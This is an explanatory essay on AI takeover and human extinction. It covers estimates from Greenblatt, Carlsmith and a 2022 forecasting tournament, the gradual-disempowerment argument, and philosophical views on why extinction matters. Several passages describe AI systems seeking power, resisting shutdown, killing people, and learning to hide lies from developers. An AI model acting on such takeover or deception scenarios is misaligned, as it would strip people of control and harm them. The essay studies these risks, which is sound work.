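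After publishing the 2025 notes, he became less optimistic again. Replying to a reader, he put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity at about 35 per cent, and the chance of something like extinction at about 25 per cent. He seems to have meant extinction from industrial expansion alone. If so, adding his earlier figures for the other two causes would bring the total risk of extinction back to about a third.

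### Why the estimates differ

Greenblatt's result depends most on his 85 per cent chance that an AI would have some reason to spare people. The reader who invented the example about stars put this chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and based it mostly on possible trade with aliens. Greenblatt thinks that without such a reason an AI with effectively all power would kill everyone. If he accepted the reader's figure, his argument would give at least an 85 per cent chance of extinction.

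His 85 per cent estimate looks somewhat high given his later remarks. He gave about a 35 per cent chance that an AI would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would give it enough reason to spare people, but only if it cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If both conditions held and the two chances were independent, the AI would have about an 84 per cent chance of having at least one of these reasons. If there were only an even chance that both conditions held, that figure would fall to about 59 per cent.

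Another critic of Greenblatt's notes expects about 89 per cent of people to die if there is a takeover. This critic thinks that superintelligence will probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone:

- a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number alive, as if in a zoo
- an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people
- a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent

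These figures include futures in which no takeover happens. The 89 per cent seems to come from counting only the first two groups as takeovers, which together make up 37 per cent of cases. If everyone dies in the first group and half of humanity dies in the second, the average death toll in a takeover is 33 ÷ 37, or about 89 per cent of humanity.

This calculation leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up another 13 per cent of all cases, the average would fall to 33 ÷ 50, or 66 per cent. So part of the gap between this critic and Greenblatt comes from what counts as a takeover.

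They also disagree about what would happen. The critic argues that people would fight rather than let industry make the Earth uninhabitable, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly fail. For example, an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but a massacre may follow its defeat.

This argument is strongest while people can still fight. Greenblatt's estimate is about an AI that already has effectively all power, and such an AI might be able to move people into shelters even if they resisted.

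The critic also compares takeovers with plane crashes. Most accidents involving airliners kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only crashes within a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers. The critic thinks that, similarly, few combinations of power and goals would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity.

Disasters that affect many separate places often leave survivors. The Second World War killed roughly 3 per cent of the world's population. An AI might start a larger war, or release a disease to weaken its enemies and stop once it had won. Either could kill a billion people or more without killing everyone.

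Finally, the critic argues that an AI might not weigh pros and cons as carefully as Greenblatt assumes. When current AI systems defy people, the critic says, it is usually because they are confused or have slipped into a malicious persona. A superintelligence with similar faults might kill everyone even if doing so was dangerous and against its own interests. Greenblatt's 20 per cent includes mistakes and irrationality, but only as one of several reasons.

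Greenblatt doesn't think the exact chance of human extinction after an AI takeover should usually change what people do. Humans would have lost control of their future whether that chance is 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

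## Losing the future while people survive

After a nuclear war, the survivors might be cold and hungry, but nobody would be trying to stop them from rebuilding. The survivors of an AI takeover would live in a world ruled by the AI. Even if it left them alone on a few islands, it would hold the rest of the planet and could step in as soon as their plans conflicted with its own.

An AI disaster could be an existential catastrophe even if the AI didn't kill everyone. Bostrom suggests in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that people would eventually rebuild civilisation even if it collapsed completely. Anyone who thinks a collapse would be permanent needs to explain why people wouldn't recover. One explanation would be that an AI controlled the world and prevented recovery.

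A takeover might be even more final than extinction from another cause. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from the research group Forethought, suggests that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably develop intelligence and technology while the Earth was still habitable, though Bostrom thinks this is far from certain. If an AI controlled the planet, however, a new species would have no better chance of taking control than the human survivors would.

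### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes based on whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", the stage at which its productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest possible. The definitions below are his, and the AI examples are only illustrations.

| Class | What happens | How AI might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | An AI kills everyone, then breaks down because it can't maintain itself |
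| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | An AI that people built to prevent dangerous research blocks all new technology for ever |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and can't put this right | An AI takes over, leaves people one comfortable planet and uses everything else for something worthless |
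| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, then loses them permanently | People control AI safely for thousands of years, then lose control |

In the first example, the AI has to break down because Bostrom's broad definition of "humanity" arguably includes AI. If an AI killed every human and went on to develop mature technology, the result would be a flawed realisation. One of Bostrom's examples of a flawed realisation is a future in which machines without conscious experience replace people, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. In his scheme, the risk of an AI killing everyone and the risk of an AI keeping a few survivors under its control can belong to the same class.

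Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but calling a future "flawed" requires a judgement about what is valuable. Bostrom thinks some cases would be uncontroversial, such as a small population living miserably in a ruined environment while powerful technology goes unused. People are more likely to disagree about the comfortable planet.

### Deaths and lost potential

The number of deaths doesn't settle whether a disaster is existential. Each combination is possible:

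| | Humanity keeps its potential | Humanity loses its potential for good |
|---|---|---|
| Many deaths | An AI releases a disease that kills four billion people, but the survivors shut it down and rebuild | An AI kills most people and keeps the rest under its control for ever |
| Few deaths | AI agents break into a company, as they did at Hugging Face in July 2026, and people regain control | AI systems take over almost without bloodshed and never give up power |

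To picture the last case, suppose AI systems already run the banks, power grids and military drones of every major country, and one day they all stop following instructions. A few hundred people die trying to storm data centres. The next morning the shops open and pensions arrive as usual, but no government or election can change what the systems do. If this lasts forever, it is an existential catastrophe even though almost everyone survives.

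RAND's doubts about extinction mostly don't apply to this kind of catastrophe, because the AI doesn't have to reach everyone or have a reason to kill anyone. But it still has to take over and keep control permanently.

### Carlsmith's argument from power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by permanently disempowering humanity, whether or not it kills everyone. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and are better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.

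His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. The percentages are his 2021 estimates of the chance that each premise is true, given the ones before it.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
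4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40 per cent).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying the six probabilities in Joe Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" gives about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. Carlsmith calls the figures rough and unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10 per cent. The first five premises, which end in humanity's permanent disempowerment, give a little over 5 per cent on their own, so he treats that outcome as almost equivalent to existential catastrophe. The calculation doesn't depend on how many people die.

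The fifth premise covers a very large step, from a trillion dollars of damage (roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas) to people losing control of the world. Carlsmith thinks the damage might grow because the systems, unlike nuclear contamination, would resist people's efforts to stop them.

He expects people to catch many early attempts, and thinks their response might well be enough. But if developers respond to an early failure by penalising the AI for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. More capable systems might then cause fewer visible problems, and people might wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

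People could survive but lose control of the future even if no single AI ruled the world. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans, even though no single human or institution rules the world. AI systems could also gain much of their power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services.

Carlsmith admits he hadn't thought much about the sixth premise. It could be false if the AI systems used their power to create a good future, perhaps because they were happy or shared some human values. He also thinks sharing power with AI might turn out to be right, but that people should choose this knowingly and not have it forced on them.

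### Losing control without a coup

Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if no AI did this.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. A belief that destroys everyone who holds it usually dies out with them. People also influence these systems directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on people may matter more. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

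Many separate decisions to adopt AI could remove this dependence. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI will tend to beat one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that money would go elsewhere by default, and people would have less influence over what the economy produced.

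The nearest existing example is a state that lives on oil revenue. Such governments depend less on taxes from their citizens, which Kulveit and colleagues say can make them less responsive to what citizens want. But Norway was a democracy before it found its large oil reserves and still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive after a government loses some of the dependence on its citizens that helped create them. Norway does still need its citizens, though, to pay taxes, run its hospitals and serve in its army.

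Governments could solve the economic problem by taxing the profits from AI and giving everyone an income. But people would then rely on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes, so it would have more power over them and less reason to listen to them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

People might do well for a long time under these conditions. Kulveit and colleagues describe *relative disempowerment*, in which people could live comfortably on investments or state payments while AI systems made most of the decisions and used most of the resources. In *absolute disempowerment*, people could no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies had bid up the price of land and energy. This could end in extinction, but the researchers consider even relative disempowerment an enormous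 loss of human potential.

A gradual process gives people time to react. They could measure how many major decisions AI makes, require human approval for important ones, or limit what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but think limits on AI would mostly buy time, because countries that adopted them alone could fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still prevent the outcome, but they know of no concrete and plausible plan.

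*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests why people might not recover control later. Economists who can foresee a crisis quit governments that only react to the latest one, and within decades those governments lose the ability to plan. Governments wouldn't rebuild it, because they would have to spend money on people when spending it on AI seemed better. This mechanism is possible, but no one has observed it.

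Another paper, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. But if AI weakened governments and economies badly enough, it might also disrupt the chip factories and power stations it needs to keep improving. People's loss of power might then stall while they could still reverse it.

### Could people regain control?

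Human tyrannies end because dictators die, their supporters change sides, or other countries defeat them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could remove some of these weaknesses. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty never faded. A world government would also have no foreign rivals. The paper is mainly about people using AI to stay in power, but an AI that had taken over could presumably use the same methods.

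Space might make a regime even harder to remove. Nobody knows whether star systems will be much easier to defend than to attack. If they are, whoever holds them first could in principle keep them indefinitely, according to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*.

Claims about such long periods rest on little evidence. Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he calls his own discussion of this "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*.

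A regime would have to be extremely stable to last indefinitely. If it had a 1 per cent chance of falling each century, it would have only an even chance of lasting 6,900 years. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it would need a risk of about 1 in 14 million per century. No human institution has been nearly that stable, although a machine that could check and copy itself exactly might do better.

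But the end of an AI regime wouldn't necessarily return power to people. Another AI might replace it, or the AI systems might fight each other and destroy the Earth in the process. Chimpanzees have gained nothing from the fall of human empires. Human disempowerment would be permanent even if no single AI ruled forever, as long as people could never take over when one fell.

People would probably have their best chance early on, while the AI systems still needed human workers, who could go on strike or sabotage the machines. After that, each generation would know less about how to run the world without AI.

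People and AI might also agree to share power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has copied itself so widely that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer, so they might decide to live with it. He doubts this would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still seek more power and would keep getting chances to gain it. A deal might last longer if several AI systems kept each other in check and some of them aimed to preserve people's share.

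### Would a comfortable life under AI be a catastrophe?

Suppose the AI spares people, cures diseases, ends poverty and leaves everyone on Earth in peace. It also takes the rest of the universe, and no human decision ever again affects anything important. The people in this world might be happier than almost anyone alive today, and it would sound odd to call their situation a catastrophe.

Bostrom's 2002 paper gives life imprisonment, as well as death, as an example of a "terminal" outcome for one person. A prisoner can be warm, healthy and well fed and still have lost most of what they could have done with their life. The comparison with prison is less convincing for people born after the takeover, who might never want anything the AI forbade. But they would have no protection if the AI changed its mind. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an economy they can neither understand nor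 influence to cattle on an industrial farm, which are also fed and housed.

The size of the share could matter to these people too. In his later paper, Bostrom argues that with mature technology, people who lived as software could live for an almost unlimited time, depending on the resources they controlled. Someone with one planet might then have a far shorter life than someone with a galaxy. So even a person who cared only about those already alive might consider the loss enormous. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks a thousand good years on Earth would be enough.

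Another reason to worry doesn't depend on filling the universe with people. Bostrom argues that humanity may be badly confused about what is valuable, so it should keep the ability to learn and change course. A comfortable but powerless humanity could still learn, but not change course. If it discovered that the AI was treating other minds cruelly, for instance, it could only ask the AI to stop.

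Even people who follow these debates closely often don't call such outcomes "doom". In December 2025, an online poll asked people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) for the mildest AI outcome they would still call doom. About 80 per cent of the 21 who answered didn't count disempowerment. The respondents were too few, and chose to take part, so the poll can't show what anyone else thinks. But any probability of doom given by those who didn't count disempowerment would exclude it.

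## Estimates of catastrophe and of extinction

If the finish-the-job argument is right, a catastrophe caused by AI should be more likely to end in extinction than other kinds of catastrophe. There have been no AI catastrophes to test this against, but forecasters have estimated the chances of global catastrophe and of extinction for several hazards. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives roughly the share of catastrophes that they expect to kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this share *e*.

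### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most useful figures come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported in 2023. Of its 169 participants, 89 were "superforecasters", who had done unusually well at predicting events up to about two years ahead. The other 80 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk generally. The participants exchanged arguments for months and could win money for persuading each other.

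The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. It counted any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100, mostly from a post by the institute and Rose Hadshar. The last column is the chance of extinction divided by the chance of catastrophe.

| Hazard | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
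|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear war | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 8.6% |

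The ratio is higher for AI than for any other hazard in the table, as we would expect if the argument is correct. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

Asteroids and other natural events have the second-highest of the superforecasters' ratios, well above that of nuclear war, which shows that a hazard's ratio can be fairly high even if nothing targets the survivors. Natural events may rank this high because a large enough impact could ruin harvests everywhere at once.

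The ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk for engineered pathogens may be closer to the ratio for AI than the table suggests. The institute asked about engineered pathogens only in short surveys before and after the main tournament, because it worried that written arguments might help someone make a weapon. According to a post by the institute and Bridget Williams, only seven biosecurity experts completed the second survey. Their median estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens was 1 per cent, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. If they put the chance of a catastrophe at 4 per cent or less, their ratio would be at least as high as the AI experts'.

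Both groups' figures imply that most AI catastrophes would leave more than 5,000 people alive. Even on the AI experts' figures, three out of four would. The forecasts don't cover what would happen to the last 5,000, although the argument is partly about those people.

### What the ratios measure

The ratios reflect what participants believed in 2022, and some may have held those beliefs because they already knew the argument. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. AI risk is a common topic in that movement.

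The high ratio for AI could also have a simpler explanation. Nuclear wars vary in scale, and one could kill a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) without coming close to killing everyone. An AI that had killed that many people might already have defeated several governments, so it would be unusually powerful. Such an AI might be likely to cause extinction even if it never sought out survivors.

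The ratio also depends on the date. For AI, the superforecasters' ratio is 1 per cent for 2030, 4 per cent for 2050 and 18 per cent for 2100. This increase makes sense if only a much more capable AI could finish the job. But their ratio for nuclear war rises too, from 0.2 per cent for 2030 to 1.9 per cent for 2100, and the argument doesn't explain why.

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The ratio for AI was 5 per cent among the 16 superforecasters who did this best, and 8 per cent among the five AI experts who did it best. These groups are very small, and someone who is good at guessing other people's opinions may not be good at predicting extinction. The institute notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another.

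### Why forecasters doubted that AI would kill everyone

In the teams' summaries of their members' arguments, a common reason for doubt was the practical difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. Others doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down remote peoples who posed no threat to it.

One team thought the armed forces of several nuclear powers would probably try to stop an AI while it was trying to gain control of mines, robots and the supply of computer chips. Other participants suggested that AI might make it easier to develop countermeasures against biological weapons. An AI might also prefer controlling people to killing them.

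Other forecasters replied that an advanced AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of, or kill people as a side effect. In one team's example, an AI removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

Some participants doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could do all human work, or had changed the world just as profoundly. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent, compared with 0.225 per cent for extinction from AI without it. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent. These increases are approximate, because the question with the assumption didn't say that AI had to be the cause.

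The participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of them might give different answers today.

### Other estimates, from 2008 to 2026

Few other surveys asked about both catastrophe and extinction. One was held at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimates were a 5 per cent chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100 and a 5 per cent chance that it would cause human extinction. Taken literally, these figures imply that a superintelligence that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

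In *The precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6 overall, with 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His figures include permanent collapse and dystopia, so they aren't directly comparable with the tournament's figures for extinction.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question was about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered it, the median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These figures cover extinction and disempowerment together.

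*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers in the survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, who included leaders in AI safety, how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The question didn't mention AI, so the estimates cover both outcomes from any cause. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

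In September 2026, Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction alone at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. The superforecasters' median estimate in 2022 was 0.03 per cent by 2050, so his is more than 300 times theirs despite its earlier deadline. The large advances in AI since 2022 probably don't explain the whole gap, because some people already gave very high estimates then.

### Why these numbers are weak evidence

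The results depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median. Slightly different wording and advances in AI since 2023 may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be more worried than most.

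About half of the experts who joined the tournament dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who stayed were willing to spend months debating human extinction, so they may have taken the risk more seriously than their colleagues did.

Estimates can also depend heavily on the form of the question. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought that this would affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts mostly had settled views and the superforecasters were used to thinking about probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would bring the AI experts' 3 per cent below the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

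No one has a track record of predicting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that it is hard to find short-term events that would show who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions resolved by mid-2025. These results therefore don't help much in deciding which group to trust about 2100.

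Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate barely changed either side's views. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, because they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

The medians also do not show how much individuals disagreed. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that seven of the 163 tournament participants who gave a figure for extinction from AI put it at exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent, so the median gives little idea of what a typical participant thought.

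### Estimating risk from the ways humanity might survive

Another way to reach an estimate is to list the ways humanity might survive and ask how likely each is to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, consider four:

- AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard.
- Humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
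- Some powerful AI systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

In this model, AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The overall risk is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each has a 90 per cent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the risk is about 6 per cent, and if each has a 10 per cent chance, the risk is about 66 per cent.

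Cappelen and colleagues argue that only someone very confident about survival can dismiss the risk. For example, someone may be 80 per cent sure that scientific limits or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI. To put the total risk below 5 per cent, that person must also be more than 75 per cent sure that humanity would survive such AI if it were built.

Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead, so their figures aren't comparable with forecasts for 2100. Over such a long period, people would have to keep control of one new generation of AI after another. They argue that safety methods would sometimes fall behind, and that enough of these dangerous periods could make destruction likely even if each was short.

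The result also depends on how many ways of surviving you include. Adding a fifth with a 50 per cent chance of working would halve the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept that there could be other ways but doubt that including them would justify the most optimistic estimate.

Their estimates cover more than extinction. They also count humanity as destroyed if its population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. They don't count it as destroyed if AI rules but people still have a good deal of personal freedom.

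Multiplying a 6 per cent risk of destruction by Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover would give about a 1.6 per cent risk of extinction. The 25 per cent figure is probably too low for this calculation, because it also covers milder takeovers that Cappelen and colleagues wouldn't count as destroying humanity.

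## Why the last deaths might matter most

Many philosophers think the death toll leaves out most of what humanity would lose by going extinct. A disaster that killed everyone would cause about 83 million more deaths than one that killed 99 per cent of humanity. Judged by deaths alone, an AI that finished the job would therefore make the catastrophe only about 1 per cent worse.

### Parfit's comparison

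The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of the argument in the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. He guessed that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between the two wars, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

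His reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, while the Earth could stay habitable for about a billion more. If even 1 per cent of people survived, nearly all of human history might still be to come, whereas extinction would end it.

Parfit suggested more than one reason to care about this lost history. A review of Ord's book in The New York Review of Books emphasises the happiness that future people would never have. Coghlan's *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* emphasises progress in ethics, which Parfit thought religion had held back and which might advance further than any other subject.

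The comparison assumes, without saying so, that the surviving 1 per cent would recover and that their descendants would have good lives. This is fairly plausible after a nuclear war but much less so after an AI takeover. If an AI killed 99 per cent of people and kept the rest under its control for ever, humanity would already have lost most of the future that Parfit cared about. Killing the survivors later would add many deaths but remove little more of that future. So his argument gives a special reason to protect the last survivors only if they have some chance of regaining control.

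### The total view

On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it. A happy life in the year 3000 counts as much as a happy life today, and it is a loss if that life never happens.

We can roughly estimate what this implies for the two wars. Suppose that in peacetime the population would stay at 8.3 billion, and that after the 99 per cent war it would grow by 1 per cent a year until it returned to that level about 460 years later. Suppose also that every year of life is equally good. Compared with peace, the 99 per cent war then loses about 3 trillion years of life, mostly because there are so few people during the recovery.

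If humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years, the survivors of the 99 per cent war and their descendants would still live about 80 trillion years in total. The 100 per cent war eliminates all of those years, so the difference between the two wars is more than 26 times the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. On these assumptions, Parfit is right as long as humanity would otherwise last more than about 730 years.

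But this result depends on the survivors' chance of recovering. If that chance were less than about even, and they would soon die out if they failed to recover, the 99 per cent war would already have destroyed more than half of the expected future, and the larger difference would be between peace and the 99 per cent war.

Whether the last deaths matter most also depends on how dangerous later centuries would be. In a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the philosopher David Thorstad notes that if the risk of extinction stayed at 20 per cent in every century, eliminating this century's risk would be worth at most five times the value of one century. At that level of risk, the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war in the example above would be about a fifth larger than the difference between the two wars. So people who expect humanity to remain in great danger have less reason to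 agree with Parfit.

Parfit didn't accept the total view. It implies that a large enough population whose lives were barely worth living would be better than ten billion very happy people, which he called the "repugnant conclusion". The New York Review of Books article objects that if we count the whole future at full value, we could become "moral slaves to that future" and neglect living people for the sake of people who might never exist. But someone could think extinction would be by far the worst outcome without thinking people must sacrifice everything to prevent it.

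### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists now or will exist whatever happens. The survivors' possible descendants fit neither description, because they don't exist yet and will be born only if the survivors live. On this view, if they are never born, that is worse for nobody.

A war that kills 99 per cent of people causes 99 times as many deaths as killing the remaining 1 per cent would add. The last 1 per cent of deaths therefore count about as much as any other 1 per cent. They might count slightly less, since people who had just lived through such a war would probably have had shorter and harder lives ahead.

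The philosopher Jan Narveson used this kind of view to argue that people have no duty to keep the species going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. On her account, people who never exist can't reject anything, so causing extinction is wrong only because of what it does to people who do exist. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) replies that merely possible people might have a claim to exist. If they do, a contractualist could count the lost future too.

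Parfit raised a problem for person-affecting views. Suppose a government adopts an energy policy that involves burying nuclear waste, which will poison people in 300 years. The policy also changes where people live and whom they marry, so that everyone alive by then is someone who wouldn't otherwise have been born. If the victims' lives are still worth living, the policy isn't worse for any of them. Someone with a strict person-affecting view then has trouble explaining what is wrong with it.

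Even on a person-affecting view, it would be terrible if an AI killed everyone. A 1 per cent chance of 8.3 billion deaths is, on average, as bad as 83 million certain deaths, more than the population of France. But on this view, there is no special reason to worry that an AI would kill 100 per cent of people rather than 99 per cent.

### Culture, unfinished projects and the species

Other philosophers think humanity's survival matters for reasons beyond the well-being of future people. Parfit mentioned science, art and moral progress, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods". Coghlan adds law, medicine, architecture and the diversity of human cultures.

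Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses the idea that humanity has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art might be. Others argue that earlier generations made sacrifices for their descendants, and that those sacrifices might be wasted if there were no descendants to benefit. According to *Ethics of existential risk*, Ord also considers humanity's cosmic significance. If there is no other intelligent life, humans may be the only beings in the universe that can tell right from wrong.

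These reasons apply differently to the two wars. The species survives the 99 per cent war and disappears in the 100 per cent war, so its value is lost only if the last 1 per cent of people die too. The same is true of humanity's cosmic significance. Culture is different because the 99 per cent war would destroy much of it. Almost any large group of survivors would have a copy of Shakespeare, but a language spoken in only one valley would probably die out.

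A person can value the species for its own sake and still disagree with Parfit. Going from peace to the 99 per cent war causes about 8.1 billion more deaths than going from the 99 per cent war to the 100 per cent war. To think the second step is worse, this person would have to value humanity's continued existence more than those 8.1 billion lives, or also count the well-being of future people.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to the idea that humanity has this kind of extra value. He imagines a future in which every life is barely not worth living, and assumes that extinction would be better. He then improves the lives one at a time until all are barely worth living, at which point survival is better.

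If only well-being matters, survival is better than extinction when the good in these lives outweighs the bad. If humanity also has value beyond well-being, survival can be better even when these lives contain more bad than good. Fanciullo finds this conclusion implausible, and thinks defenders of the extra value could avoid it only by setting an arbitrary limit on when that value counts.

They could also accept it. People often put up with hardship to keep a language or a religion alive, and we don't usually think they are making a mistake. But they choose this hardship, whereas future people would have no choice about being born into it.

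### Could extinction be a gain?

Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be a loss. In the New Statesman (2021), Roger Crisp argues that it isn't unreasonable to think that no amount of happiness could make up for an hour of torture. If that is right, he says, the best outcome might be for an asteroid to wipe us out immediately, because there would be no more torture.

Most people who have suffered badly are still glad to be alive. Crisp answers that people find it hard to remember what agony is like. He quotes the writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered terribly from a tumour and said during a remission that her pains had vanished so completely that she couldn't remember them.

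On this view, the 100 per cent war might be the best of Parfit's three outcomes, because peace and the 99 per cent war would both lead to many more generations in which some people suffer agony. The total view can also favour extinction over survival, but only if the future would contain more suffering than happiness. An AI that kept people alive in permanent misery might create such a future.

Parfit later asked whether human history as a whole would turn out to be worth it. Mogensen writes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit leaned towards yes but reached no firm conclusion. Toby Handfield thinks our descendants may eventually face a conflict. Their attachments to each other and to their projects would give them reason to carry on, while impartial reasons would favour ending the species. His argument is about how humanity should eventually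 end, so it doesn't imply that extinction would be good now.

### Going extinct and being extinct

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Émile Torres applied these views to AI by asking whether it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone. Torres doubts this will happen, but uses the scenario to distinguish *going extinct*, the process by which people die out, from *being extinct*, the state of the world afterwards, when no people are left. People often confuse the two.

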